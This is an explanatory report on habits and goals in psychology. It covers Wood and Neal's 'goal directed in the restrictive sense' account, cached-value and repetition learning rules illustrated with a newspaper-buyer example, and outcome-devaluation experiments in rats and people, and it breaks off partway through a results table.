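# Goal-directed but not goal-dependent: when behaviour reflects past goals that no longer operate

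## What "goal directed but not goal dependent" means

A habit is a learned disposition to give a particular response when a familiar cue appears. Most habits begin when a person wants an outcome, finds an action that produces it, and repeats the action in the same surroundings until the surroundings alone can trigger it. The action still tends to produce that outcome, even when the person isn't thinking of it. This is a problem for both psychology and the philosophy of action, because people usually explain an act by what the agent was trying to achieve, and here the agent may not have been trying to achieve anything.

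In this report, a goal is an outcome that an agent represents and values, so that the representation can guide what the agent does. In *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (2007), the psychologists Wendy Wood and David Neal give the example of someone who buys a particular newspaper each morning along with a coffee. At first a goal guides the purchase, such as getting information or passing the time. With repetition, the purchase becomes part of the coffee routine and depends less and less on that goal. Eventually, seeing the barista or ordering is enough to trigger it. The buyer may still have the goal, but Wood and Neal claim that it no longer produces the purchase.

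### The 2007 model

The first of three principles in Wood and Neal's account of habit is that contexts cue habits. A context can be a place, another person or the preceding action. It comes to cue a response after the two have regularly occurred together, either through simple association or because past rewards have made the context itself attractive.

The second principle is that no goal stands between the cue and the response. Wood and Neal exclude both a goal to achieve some outcome, such as being informed, and a bare intention to respond, such as the intention to buy the paper. They also exclude unconscious goals. A cue might remind the buyer, below the level of awareness, of wanting the news, and that want might then produce the purchase. This act would be automatic but would still depend on a goal, so speed and lack of thought are weak evidence that an act is a habit. Wood and Neal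 instead distinguish habits from goal-dependent acts by their flexibility. Someone with an active goal to be healthy may skip dessert one day and take a walk the next, since either serves the goal, whereas a habit produces the same response each time. Moors, Boddez and De Houwer, in *The power of goal-directed processes*, also hold that goal-directed processes can be fairly automatic, although they think such processes explain far more behaviour than Wood and Neal allow.

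Habits and goals still affect each other in limited ways, which the third principle describes. Goals lead people to repeat an action until it becomes a habit, and later bring them to the places where its cues are. People also infer from their habits what they must have wanted. When a habit conflicts with a present goal, a person can hold the response back with effort. But a goal cannot change the habit immediately, because the memory behind it changes slowly, over many repetitions. For example, a newspaper buyer who decides on Monday to save the money still has the habit on Tuesday.

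### What "restrictive sense" restricts

The phrase in this section's title comes from Wood and Neal's defence of the second principle. They observe that people typically form habits while pursuing goals, so performing a habit often promotes the outcome they once wanted. In their words, "habits may blindly carry out the work of the goal" that first prompted the repetition. They conclude that a habit can be "goal directed in this restrictive sense" without being goal dependent.

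Behaviour is goal dependent if it would not occur, or would take a different form, without a currently active goal, whether conscious or unconscious. Wood and Neal argue that habits are not goal dependent.

The restrictive sense is not defined further, so its meaning has to be inferred from the surrounding argument. In the ordinary sense, a person who acts for a goal will stop if the outcome loses its worth and will try something else if the action fails. A person who acts "blindly" does neither. The behaviour is still goal-directed in a historical sense, in that it tends to bring about a certain outcome because someone once pursued that outcome by this means. This leaves open whether anything in the agent now aims at the outcome.

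A habit is also directed at the old goal that formed it. Wood and Neal discuss a driver who sets out for the grocery store and, on familiar streets, ends up at work. The habit achieved its old goal, getting to work, but defeated the only goal the driver had that day. So a habit can be goal directed in the restrictive sense and still be a mistake given what the agent wants now.

Wood and Neal offer some figures on how often habits serve what people want. Across 33 studies, habit strength correlated at .43 with how favourable people's goals were towards the behaviour. In diary studies, only about a quarter of the responses that people wanted to change were strongly habitual. These results fit the idea that habits originate in goals, but they cannot establish it because, as Wood and Neal note, people also infer their goals from their habits, so the correlation could arise in the other direction.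 For example, someone who has bought a newspaper for ten years may conclude that she cares about the news.

### Four states of a goal

"No goal is operating" can mean four different things, depending on what has happened to the goal.

If the buyer wants the news this morning and that want helps to produce or guide the purchase, it is an occurrent goal, one that is active now, and the claim that no goal is operating is false. But a goal can also be in someone's mind without affecting what they do. Wood and Neal think this is common. Where a habit and a goal favour the same response, they regard the goal as an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies the act without contributing to it. Their evidence comes from studies of driving, recycling, blood donation, voting and other everyday behaviour, in which people's goals stopped predicting what they later did once their habits were moderate or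 strong. Saying that no goal is operating when someone thinks about the news while reaching for the paper is a bold claim about causes, and a failure of prediction across many people is only indirect evidence of what caused one person's purchase.

A standing goal is one that the agent still has but that is not currently active. If asked, the buyer would say that she likes to keep up with events, but this does not come to mind at the counter. In this case, the claim is only that the goal is inactive when she acts. It may have brought her to the café, and it may take over again if something disturbs the routine. Wood and Neal describe a study of students transferring to a new university that showed something like this. Students with a strong habit of reading the newspaper kept it up when the circumstances in which they read stayed the same, whatever their goals about reading at the new university.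 When the circumstances changed, the habit lapsed and their behaviour came into line with their goals.

Or the buyer may have abandoned the goal. She now reads everything on her phone and has no use for the paper, but buys it anyway. In this case, "no goal is operating" means that the behaviour has continued after the reason for it has gone. Wood and Neal cite Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's synthesis of 47 studies of interventions that had changed people's goals. For behaviour that people can perform often and in stable settings, such as wearing a seat belt, the change in goals produced only a small change in behaviour (0.22 standard deviations). For behaviour that gives habits little chance to form, such as enrolling in a course, the change was 0.74 standard deviations. These results show that behaviour can fail to follow a change of goal. They do not quite show abandonment, since a person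 can adopt a new goal and keep the old one.

Finally, the agent may never have represented the goal at all. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, note that habits may also form simply because a context and a response occur together. Suppose a customer happens to drum on the counter whenever the coffee machine runs, and after some months the noise alone sets her drumming. She never wanted anything from it. The restrictive sense doesn't apply here, because there was never a goal for the habit to serve. This is true even if the drumming happens to be useful, for example by getting the barista's attention.

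The last three cases differ in what the agent would say, what she would do if the routine broke down, and how the behaviour began. An observer at the counter could not tell them apart by watching one ordinary morning.

### Three uses of "goal directed"

Much of the confusion about habits comes from the term "goal-directed", which has a strict meaning in research on animal learning, due largely to the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill quotes Dickinson's 2016 definition in his lecture notes *Instrumental Actions*. An action is goal-directed if two representations jointly produce it "in a way that rationalizes the action as instrumental for attaining the goal". One represents the causal relation between the action and its outcome, and the other represents the outcome's current value. Butterfill compares the pair to a belief and a desire. For example, someone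 buys a paper because she believes that buying it will inform her and she wants to be informed.

Moors and colleagues put the contrast between such a process and a stimulus-driven one in a notation that makes the difference easy to see. S is a stimulus, R a response, O an outcome and v the value set on it, and square brackets enclose what the agent represents:

- goal-directed: S → [S:R1–O1v] [S:R2–O2v] → [R1] → R1
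- stimulus-driven: S → [S–R] → R

On the upper line, the buyer at the counter represents two options, such as buying the paper and looking at her phone, along with the outcome she expects from each and how much she values it. The better option produces a tendency to act, which leads to the act. A process with only one option and one valued outcome would still count as goal-directed. On the lower line, the stimulus triggers the response directly. This process doesn't represent the outcome, so a change in the outcome's value can't affect it. Experimenters can therefore test for goal-direction by changing an outcome's value, or its connection with the action, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Some define goal-direction by this test. *Hierarchical Action Control*, for example, counts an action as goal-directed if and only if it proves sensitive to both kinds of change.

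The historical use is Wood and Neal's. Butterfill defends a relative of it, and his argument is worth following because it goes further than theirs. If a habitual process produced an action, then a connection between a stimulus and that action caused it. The connection grew strong because rewarding outcomes followed the action often enough in the past. Habitual processes exist to enable agents to bring about such outcomes repeatedly. So the action happens now in order to bring them about, and they are its goals. (Butterfill uses "goal" for the outcome itself and "goal-state" for the intention or other mental state that links an action to it, so he can say that an action has a goal although the agent has none in mind.)

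The argument depends most on the third step, which is a claim about what habitual processes in general are for. The fact that reward strengthened this particular connection does not establish that claim. Butterfill's version also identifies a different end from Wood and Neal's in some cases. Suppose the buyer went to the counter for the news, but a friendly word from the barista strengthened the habit. The end is the news on Wood and Neal's wording, because that goal prompted the repetition, but it is the friendly word on Butterfill's. Anyone who calls a habit goal directed because of its history therefore needs to say which part of that history determines the goal.

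"Goal directed" also has an organisational use, describing behaviour that corrects itself towards an end. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* gives the example of Tom, who drinks a beer after work because he wants to get drunk. He would accept another drink with the same effect, so his drinking follows the outcome more closely than the setting. A newspaper buyer who finds the rack empty and walks on to the next kiosk shows the same pattern. Moors and colleagues describe a cycle that could produce it, in which the agent compares the present state with a goal, acts to reduce the difference, and repeats this until no difference remains. In their version the agent represents the goal. This use needs to be kept separate from Dickinson's because we can't tell from the pattern of correction alone whether the agent represents a goal.

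Habits do poorly by the organisational standard. George Miller and his colleagues objected in 1960 that stimulus-response models had no feedback process for telling whether an action was getting closer to a desired outcome. Wood and Neal's main reply is that the correction can come from outside the habit, when people notice it, infer what goal it might serve, and use that goal as a standard for adjusting what they do. This may well explain how people keep their habits in order, but it still relies on a goal to correct them, and a goal inferred afterwards need not be the one that formed the habit.

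### How much of the disagreement is verbal

Dickinson calls behaviour goal-directed only when knowledge of the outcome and its present value produce it. Habits are not produced this way, so "goal-directed habit" is a contradiction in his vocabulary. Wood and Neal can use the same words without contradiction because they are referring to the habit's origin and its usual effect. The two parties could agree on every fact about the newspaper buyer and still disagree about whether to call her purchase goal directed, but that part of the dispute is about wording, and a qualifying phrase resolves it.

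The words are misleading, though. *The Aristotelian conception of habit and its contribution to human neuroscience* describes Dickinson's early work as overtly opposing habits to teleological actions, meaning actions done for an end. "Teleological" is broader than Dickinson's definition supports. His criteria exclude one way of having an end, through present knowledge and present value, but leave open whether a behaviour might have an end because of its past.

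The term "habit" is also a problem because its definitions differ. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, notes that lay people define habits by observable features such as frequency and persistence, while scientific definitions often include the claim that no goal mediates the behaviour. Under such a scientific definition, researchers can't establish that the newspaper purchase is a habit before investigating whether a goal mediates it, because calling it a habit already implies that no goal does. De Houwer objects that this confuses the behaviour to be explained with its explanation. It is safer to describe the purchase as frequent and tied to the coffee, and to treat the absence of a goal as a claim that still needs evidence.

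Two disagreements remain after clarifying the terms. The first is causal. Wood and Neal hold that the buyer would have taken the paper this morning even if no goal had been active, and psychologists who hold that goals drive all behaviour disagree. The two sides expect different things to happen when circumstances change, so redefining terms won't settle the dispute. The second is philosophical, and concerns whether the purchase is still *for* something if no goal was active. We can define "goal directed" in a historical sense, but the definition doesn't settle whether a past goal gives a present act its purpose. Butterfill thinks past reward does, but someone could accept his whole account of the mechanism and reject that conclusion.

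### "Goal aligned"

Wood, Mazar and Neal later replaced "goal directed", which they considered ambiguous, with "goal aligned". Habits are goal aligned when they "yield a future desired state without depending on goals as underlying causal drivers". In their example, a driver's seat-belt habit fits the goal of staying safe, although she does not activate that goal, consciously or unconsciously, each time she reaches for the belt.

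The term "goal aligned" avoids suggesting that a goal is steering the behaviour. But its definition covers only whether someone desires the outcome, not why the behaviour came to produce it. The buyer who has given up on the printed news still achieves, by her purchase, the goal that formed the habit. Her purchase is therefore goal directed in the restrictive sense, but if nobody wants the result any longer, it is hard to see what it is aligned with. By contrast, if the customer's drumming on the counter happens to bring her coffee sooner, and she likes that, the drumming is goal aligned even though no one ever pursued anything by it. "Goal aligned" is therefore a good term for the match between what a habit brings about and what a person wants. For behaviour that remains from a past goal, "goal directed in the historical sense" is more exact, though clumsier.

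Anyone judging a particular case should first ask how the past goal came to shape the behaviour, then whether that goal still controls it and, if not, whether another goal has replaced it. If no goal is in control, the next question is whether the behaviour's history or present organisation nonetheless gives it a purpose, and then whether that purpose is the agent's own. Agents that store no explicit goals are best considered last, because it is unclear what it would mean for a goal to be active in them.

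## How past goals shape a learned behaviour

A goal can lead someone to form a habit without becoming part of that habit. Habits change slowly, so the habit can outlast the goal. In a passage that Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) quote, William James wrote that people find themselves doing what they are accustomed to do "without any consciously formed purpose or anticipation of results". Anyone judging such a case needs to know which effects of the goal remain in the behaviour and how much they reveal about the goal.

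### From pursuit to habit

The process starts with repetition in one setting, as when the newspaper buyer gets her paper with her morning coffee. This kind of repetition is common. Wood and Neal cite diary studies in which students and other adults noted once an hour what they were doing. People tended to repeat about 45% of the recorded behaviours in the same place almost every day.

Memory links a response to a cue only if the two keep occurring together, so repetition alone isn't enough to form a habit. If the newspaper buyer went to different shops at different hours, she might buy just as many papers without forming a habit.

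Sometimes the goal itself specifies the cue, as when someone plans to put down her fork after every bite. But people also learn cues they never chose. In a 1988 experiment that Wood and Neal describe, participants indicated as quickly as they could where a shape had appeared on a screen. On some trials the order of the preceding shapes predicted the next position, though the experimenters didn't mention this. The participants became faster and more accurate on those trials. People in such experiments typically can't report the sequence, and in a later study they couldn't stop using it even when told to. The participants wanted to do the task but had no goal of tying each response to the ones before it.

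The goal explains why the newspaper buyer kept buying papers, but it may not explain what triggers the purchase now. The barista became a cue because he happened to be there.

Wood and Neal place the link between cue and response in procedural memory, which holds skills and changes slowly. They see this slowness as useful because it preserves what has usually worked. When researchers simulated learning in artificial neural networks, new information badly disrupted what the networks already held unless the design included a slow-learning part. But the slowness that keeps a habit from changing after one unusual morning also keeps it in place after a person has carefully decided to stop.

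### Direct and motivated cuing

Wood and Neal propose two routes by which a cue could come to produce a response without a goal in between.

The first, direct cuing, needs only association. Each time a driver gets into the car and buckles her seat belt, her mental representations of the car and of buckling are active together, and the connection between them strengthens. Eventually, getting into the car activates the buckling response.

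Wood and Neal acknowledge that although association explains how a cue could bring a response to mind, it's less clear how it makes someone perform the response. James suggested that thinking of an action tends to bring it about. But most of the evidence Wood and Neal reviewed concerned ideas that changed how people carried out an action they had already chosen. People do unintentionally copy movements they see, but the cue for a habit is often a place or an object rather than a movement. As of 2007, nobody had shown that an association between cinemas and popcorn was enough to make someone buy it.

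In motivated cuing, a setting where a response has regularly been rewarded becomes attractive itself and motivates the person to repeat the response. Wood and Neal draw on a 1996 experiment in which monkeys learned to use a lever to get juice when a light came on. Early in training, the animals' dopamine neurons, which are involved in learning from reward, became active just after the juice arrived. After several days, they became active when the light came on. Wood and Neal take this to show how a cue could acquire some of the reward's power to motivate. The evidence for the same transfer in humans was less direct.

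Motivated cuing may make the buyer feel drawn to the paper when she reaches the counter. Wood and Neal distinguish this attraction from a goal because it is diffuse. It sums up past rewards and doesn't represent any particular outcome, so it can't adjust when the paper's value to her changes. They add that the distinction holds only insofar as goals represent particular outcomes, which is how this report defines them. A feeling of wanting to act is therefore poor evidence of an occurrent goal.

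They do not choose between the two routes, and they think that both may contribute.

### Two learning rules

These routes draw on two older ideas about what strengthens a habit. *The Law of Recency* describes theories of habit acquisition as dominated by the "law of effect" (reward strengthens a response) and the "law of exercise" (repetition strengthens it). Each law can be written as a rule for updating a number.

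The law of effect gives the cached-value rule. Let Q be the stored value of a response in a given setting, r the reward that follows the response this time, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each performance:

- Q becomes Q + α(r − Q)

The term r − Q is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected. Q rises if the reward was better than expected and falls if it was worse. A small α makes Q change slowly.

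Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that habits rest on cached values. A cached value is a single number that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring, and it is "divorced from the outcomes themselves". The formula above simplifies their model, which stores a probability distribution over each value so that the agent can also track its uncertainty about that value.

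The model also handles actions that earn no immediate reward. When a rat presses a lever, food drops into a tray, and the rat has to go to the tray to eat. Since pressing earns nothing by itself, the agent updates the value of pressing towards the value it has already cached for going to the tray. The value of the food therefore spreads back to earlier actions, without any information about the food.

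Daw and colleagues contrast caching with planning. A planner stores what each action leads to and what each final outcome is worth, and calculates the value of an action when it has to choose:

- value of action a in situation s = the sum, over each situation s′ that might follow, of the probability of reaching s′ × the value of the best action available there

At the end of a sequence, the value is what the outcome is worth now. Kool et al. (2018) point out that this lets a planner change its behaviour in pursuit of a goal without relearning everything, but takes more computation than looking up a stored value.

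Daw and colleagues suggest that control passes from planning to habit because the brain relies on whichever method is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it dominates early on. With long practice at a simple task, the cached values become reliable, while each extra step of planning still adds some error. Caching then takes over, particularly for actions several steps away from the reward. On this account, the habit is an efficient substitute for pursuing the goal as long as the world stays the same.

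The law of exercise gives the repetition rule. Let H be the habit strength of a response in a given setting. After each choice:

- for the response made, H becomes H + α(1 − H)
- for every other response available, H becomes H + α(0 − H)

The reward r appears in neither line of the rule, which *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives in this form. The best-known model of this kind is in *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019), where habits develop through the direct strengthening of recent actions. The model reproduces the main experimental signs of habit, including the persistence of an action after its outcome has lost its value, although the part that forms habits does not use outcomes. A separate, goal-directed part calculates the value of each action from past rewards.

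In the model that Miller, Ludvig and colleagues present in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, goals influence which actions are repeated, and repetition strengthens those actions as habits. The habit system learns from every past action, including those that the goal-directed system selected. If the goal-directed system keeps selecting the same action in the same situation, the action is "passed on" to the habit system. In their simulation, action A earned a reward half the time and action B never did, until the odds reversed after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon valued B more highly, but habit strength continued to favour A and moved towards B only after the simulated agent had begun choosing B consistently.

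### A worked example

Suppose the news is worth 1 to the newspaper buyer, she gets it every time she buys the paper, and α is 0.1. If Q starts at 0, then after n purchases it equals 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.65 after 10 purchases and 0.995 after 50. If H also starts at 0, it takes the same values, because each purchase moves it a tenth of the way towards 1. So the two rules give identical results as long as every purchase brings her news worth 1.

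Now suppose she starts reading everything on her phone, and the printed news becomes worthless to her. The table shows what happens over ten mornings if she keeps buying the paper, and what happens if she buys a pastry at the same counter instead.

| | Planner's value | Cached value Q | Habit strength H |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 50 rewarded purchases | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| The news loses its worth, before she acts again | 0 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
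| She then buys the paper 10 more times, unrewarded | 0 | 0.35 | 0.998 |
| She buys a pastry 10 times instead | 0 | 0.995 | 0.35 |

The planner's value falls to 0 at once because it is calculated from what the news is worth to her now. Q stays at 0.995 until she buys the paper and finds it worth nothing to her, and each such purchase reduces it by a tenth. H doesn't fall while she keeps buying, however disappointing the paper is.

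The last two rows have opposite implications for getting rid of the habit. If the habit depends on a cached value, avoiding the newspaper preserves it, because the value changes only when she buys the paper. If it depends on repetition, buying the unwanted paper preserves the habit, and doing something else at the counter weakens it.

A lower Q may still be enough to produce the act. Daw and colleagues use a common choice rule in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where β sets how strongly the agent favours the higher value. If β is 5 and the only alternative has a value of 0, she buys the paper about 99% of the time when Q is 0.995 and still about 85% of the time when Q is 0.35.

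Earlier steps in the routine lag even further behind. Suppose she first walks to the newspaper rack and then buys the paper, and both steps have a cached value of 1. After ten unrewarded mornings, the value of buying falls to 0.35, but that of walking to the rack falls only to 0.74, because it follows the cached value of buying, which itself fell gradually.

### Which rule fits human habits

*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* identifies the cached-value account with motivated cuing. The repetition rule needs no reward, so it fits more naturally with direct cuing. Evidence for one rule over the other is therefore also evidence about which of Wood and Neal's routes is operating.

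Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, tested whether cached-value learning leads to habits. Ninety people chose between images that usually led to one box and occasionally to another, and either box might contain a coin. A learner who relies on cached values repeats any choice that was followed by a coin, while a planner also considers whether that choice usually leads to the box that held the coin. The researchers used this difference to estimate how much each person relied on each method. They then made one type of coin worthless and measured how much less people responded for it.

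People who had planned more during learning were quicker to give up the worthless coins. But how strongly people had learned from reward alone had no detectable relation to whether they persisted (coefficient −0.003, p = .945). This fits poorly with the view that cached values produce habits, since the strongest cached-value learners should then have persisted most. It doesn't refute the view, because everyone might form cached values, with planning determining who can override them.

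The direct evidence for repetition is better. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) used two tasks. One varied how often people chose an option separately from how much it was worth. In the other, people made choices on instruction and received no reward for them. Choosing an option more often in training led to stronger habits at test, and the researchers conclude that habits may arise without external reinforcement. But their measure showed little relation to older laboratory measures of habit or to participants' reports of their everyday habits, so it may not capture what keeps someone buying a newspaper for ten years.

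Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, also found a role for repetition. Sixty people pressed keys in response to targets on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each response. In some blocks the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions. Occasionally two targets appeared together, and the one that continued the sequence was sometimes less likely to earn a reward than the other. Models in which the habit's influence grew with the number of repetitions explained people's choices better than models in which it was constant.

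Wagner and colleagues also used the formula Q + α(r − Q), but to represent the goal-directed side of their model. In *Re-aligning models*, Miller and colleagues likewise assign cached values to goal-directed control, partly because learning from cached values and planning seem to involve largely the same brain circuits. An agent that acts on a high Q acts on an expectation of value, which some researchers call goal-directed. But Q does not represent an outcome, so it isn't a goal in the sense used here, whichever system it belongs to.

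The evidence supports repetition as one source of habits. It is less clear how much cached value also contributes, particularly outside the laboratory, where people mostly repeat actions that reward them.

### Reading a goal back from a habit

Suppose a second customer buys the same newspaper for the crossword, which she values as much as the first customer values the news. After 50 purchases each of them has a Q of 0.995, so we can't tell from Q whether a customer bought the paper for the news or the crossword.

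Even the size and reliability of the buyer's past rewards are uncertain. A Q of about 0.5 could result from many purchases each worth 0.5, many purchases that were worth 1 about half the time, or only seven purchases each worth 1.

H contains even less information. It would be the same whether someone bought the paper every morning to read it, to give it to a sick neighbour, or because their employer required it. A planner's memory, by contrast, includes what each action is expected to lead to, so anyone who could inspect it could find the goal there.

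A habit is still evidence that there was a goal, because people rarely do something fifty times for no reason. The fewer goals the act could have served, the better the habit identifies the original one. A habit of dialling one friend's number suggests a wish to speak to that friend, or at least to someone in the same house. A habit of buying a newspaper is less specific, since it might have begun with an interest in politics, a liking for crosswords or a need for something to light the fire with.

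Knowing the setting in which a habit formed can narrow down which past goal shaped it. Wood and Neal describe rats that learned to find food in a maze. At first, rats placed at a new starting point still headed for the food. After much more training, they made the turns that would have been right from the usual starting point, and so missed the food. Their turns no longer depended on where the food was, but someone who knew the maze and the usual starting point could use those turns to work out where it had been.

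A person with a habit may be no better able than an observer to tell which goal led to it, since she too may be inferring the goal from the behaviour. Wood and Neal's example is a student who habitually does homework on the computer after dinner and concludes that she cares about academic achievement. But she may have started because her parents insisted. A note she wrote in the first week would be better evidence of why she started than her sincere opinion several years later.

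### The goal pursued and the outcome that reinforced

Even a complete history may not point to a single past goal, because the outcome someone was pursuing can differ from the outcome that strengthened the behaviour. In the simple case of the newspaper buyer, the buyer came for the news, but a friendly word from the barista strengthened the habit. A behaviour can even be strengthened when the agent never gets what she was pursuing.

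A man waiting to hear about a job might check his email for an offer whenever his work becomes difficult. The offer never comes, but each check gives him a minute's relief from the work. Months later, he has lost interest in the job, but he still checks his email when his work becomes difficult.

Under the cached-value rule, the offer contributed nothing to Q because he never received it. If the relief was worth 1 each time, relief alone raised Q to 0.995 over 50 checks. His hope of an offer led him to open the inbox often enough to form the habit, but the relief reinforced it, so he would be only partly right to say that the habit is left over from his job search.

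Under the repetition rule, the relief left no direct trace either. H rose because he checked, and would have risen by the same amount if checking had been unpleasant. Hope and relief could affect the habit only by causing him to keep checking, so if he would have gone on checking for the offer anyway, the relief made no difference to the habit.

Wood and Neal's account is ambiguous here. When they explain how a habit can be goal directed in the restrictive sense, they refer to the goal that first prompted the repetition. But in motivated cuing, what makes the setting attractive is whatever reward the person experienced there, which need not be what she was after. For the man with the inbox, the first description picks out the job offer and the second picks out relief. (Whether reinforcement by relief makes relief the purpose of the checking is a further question.)

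The instructed task that Nebe and colleagues used comes close to achieving this separation in the laboratory. Participants presumably repeated their choices to follow the instructions and earn their fee of 20 Swiss francs an hour, but no external reward followed any particular choice. The separation isn't complete, because someone may find it mildly satisfying to follow an instruction correctly, and the experiment could not remove that satisfaction.

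In an everyday case, each part of the history calls for different evidence. What the man told a friend at the time is good evidence of what he was pursuing. Evidence of what reinforced the checking would come from what made it more or less frequent while the habit was forming. If he checked more in weeks of tedious work, and no less after the employer had turned him down, relief is more likely to have reinforced it.

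## Testing whether the original goal still controls the behaviour

We cannot tell whether a goal still controls a behaviour just by watching the behaviour or by knowing which goal gave rise to it. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food will behave the same way whether it is acting on a goal or out of habit, as long as the food is worth having. Dickinson and his colleague C. D. Adams therefore took away the food's value and looked at what the rats did next.

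### The devaluation test

In an outcome devaluation test, a rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less desirable to the rat while the lever is out of reach. They might let the rat eat its fill of pellets in its home cage, or give it pellets and then inject lithium chloride, which makes it ill and averse to that food. They keep the lever away because a rat that fell ill just after pressing it could learn to avoid the lever without knowing that pressing produces food.

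The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer brings food, which psychologists call extinction. If pellets still arrived, their unpleasant taste would gradually weaken even a response based on a cached value. Without pellets, the rat can adjust only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are now unpleasant. Some experimenters run both conditions in turn. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, rats had the lever for five minutes without reward and then for 25 minutes with reward. The first period measures what the rats already knew, while the second also reflects what they could learn by eating the food again.

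Pressing declines in extinction even without devaluation, and a rat that has recently been ill may do less of everything, so a drop in pressing is hard to interpret without a comparison group. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a common control, in which a second group gets the same pellets and injections but on different days. These rats have no reason to connect the food with the illness. If rats that got the two together press less than the control group, the likely cause is the food's loss of value.

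The test could in principle apply to the newspaper buyer. Suppose she subscribes to the paper's phone edition at home on Sunday. Her choice at the counter on Monday is evidence of whether she was buying the paper for the news. By Friday the evidence is weaker, because she may have learned to stop after buying several papers and leaving them unread.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that an agent can adjust straight away only if it has both kinds of knowledge in Dickinson's definition and uses them to decide whether to act. Someone who does not adjust may lack either kind, or may not be using it.

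### Contingency degradation

A companion test, contingency degradation, leaves the value of the outcome alone and changes whether the outcome depends on the act. During training, food is more likely if the rat presses than if it doesn't. The experimenters then add free food until it is equally likely either way:

- before: P(food | press) > P(food | no press)
- after: P(food | press) = P(food | no press)

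A rat that pressed in order to get food now has no reason to press, however hungry it is. If the lever simply triggers the response, the rat should keep pressing, at least for a while. For the newspaper buyer, the equivalent would be a café that starts giving every customer a free copy. She wants the news as much as before, but buying a paper no longer affects whether she gets it.

Degradation therefore tests the causal half of Dickinson's definition, while devaluation tests the half about value. But degradation has a practical drawback. The rat has to experience the new arrangement to learn about it, so experimenters can't withhold food during that phase. Free food also draws the rat to the food tray, which leaves less time for pressing, so a good control has to include free food that does not remove the reason for pressing, such as food of a different kind.

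### The evidence from rats

In 1985, Dickinson reported an experiment in which rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another whatever they did. The experimenters then devalued the earned food for some rats and the free food for others. All the rats had learned to dislike one of the foods, but only those in the first group had lost their reason to press, and they pressed less. Dickinson concluded that pressing seemed to be "controlled by knowledge about the relation between the action and the goal", a passage quoted in the lecture slides *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Action*.

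Adams reported in 1982 that this sensitivity could disappear with further training. Rats with moderate experience of the lever pressed less for a devalued food, but rats with extensive experience kept pressing. Bouton estimates that this change takes about 360 rewarded responses when the lever is continuously available. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* reports the effect in mice too. Mice with short training reduced their pressing on the lever that had produced the devalued reward, but mice with extended training did not.

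Evidence from brain damage suggests that when behaviour persists after devaluation, another form of control has taken over, rather than goal-directed control merely having failed. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* reviews experiments on the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in selecting actions. Rats with damage to its dorsolateral (upper, outer) part remained sensitive to devaluation even after extended training, while those with damage to the dorsomedial (upper, inner) part formed habits early. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* reports a similar pattern in the prefrontal cortex, where damage to the infralimbic area increased sensitivity to the reward's value and damage to the prelimbic area abolished it, whatever the amount of training.

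Damaging another part of the brain, the dorsolateral striatum, prevents persistence. That would be hard to explain if persistence were only a failure of goal-directed control, so something in the undamaged area seems to help produce the response. But most of these results show that sensitivity to the goal survives when it would normally have been lost. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* accordingly describes such damage as preventing habits from forming. This is weaker evidence that the old goal would control behaviour again if the area stopped working after a habit was established.

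### When long training isn't enough

Extended training often fails to make rats insensitive to a loss in the reward's value. In one set of experiments, Bouton and his colleagues rewarded lever presses only during a 30-second tone. Some rats had 66 sessions, with roughly 1,054 rewarded responses, about three times as many as had been enough to make rats insensitive when the lever was continuously available. They still pressed less once the pellets had become associated with illness.

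The predictability of the rewards, rather than their number, was the likely explanation. Because the pellets became available at random intervals, about half of the tones passed without one. When the researchers arranged for rats to earn at least one pellet during every tone, the rats formed a habit. Rats that earned the same total number in only half of the tones remained goal-directed. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to a behaviour when its reward is certain, and that habits then develop. However, when the cue was the lever itself sliding into the box, habits formed whether or not the reward was certain.

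Other details of training matter too. *Expected Value of Control* describes a study in which rats learned two actions, each for a different food. After extensive training, making one food unpleasant still selectively reduced the action that had earned it. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, insensitivity developed in rats working for sucrose but not in those working for grain pellets, although the two groups had pressed at similar rates in training. (There were only five rats in each group.)

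So the number of repetitions can't replace the test. If someone has bought the same newspaper for ten years, we have reason to suspect a habit, and more reason if Bouton is right about predictability, because there is always a paper on the rack. But this doesn't establish that she would buy the paper even if she didn't want the news.

### The evidence from people

For years, Tricomi and colleagues (2009) provided the only laboratory evidence that training alone could make people insensitive to devaluation. Thirty-one people lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or Fritos, with a different abstract image signalling each snack. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them, and returned to the task with no snacks on offer. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while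 the three-day group kept pressing for it.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect, using four existing tasks and variants of them. The last two attempts followed Tricomi's procedure closely, but outside a scanner.

| Experiment | Outcome, and how it lost its value | Training compared | Change in responding for the devalued outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A (74 people) | Avoiding a shock; experimenters disconnected one electrode | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Down 74% |
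| 1B (72 people) | Avoiding a loud noise; experimenters removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Down 79% |
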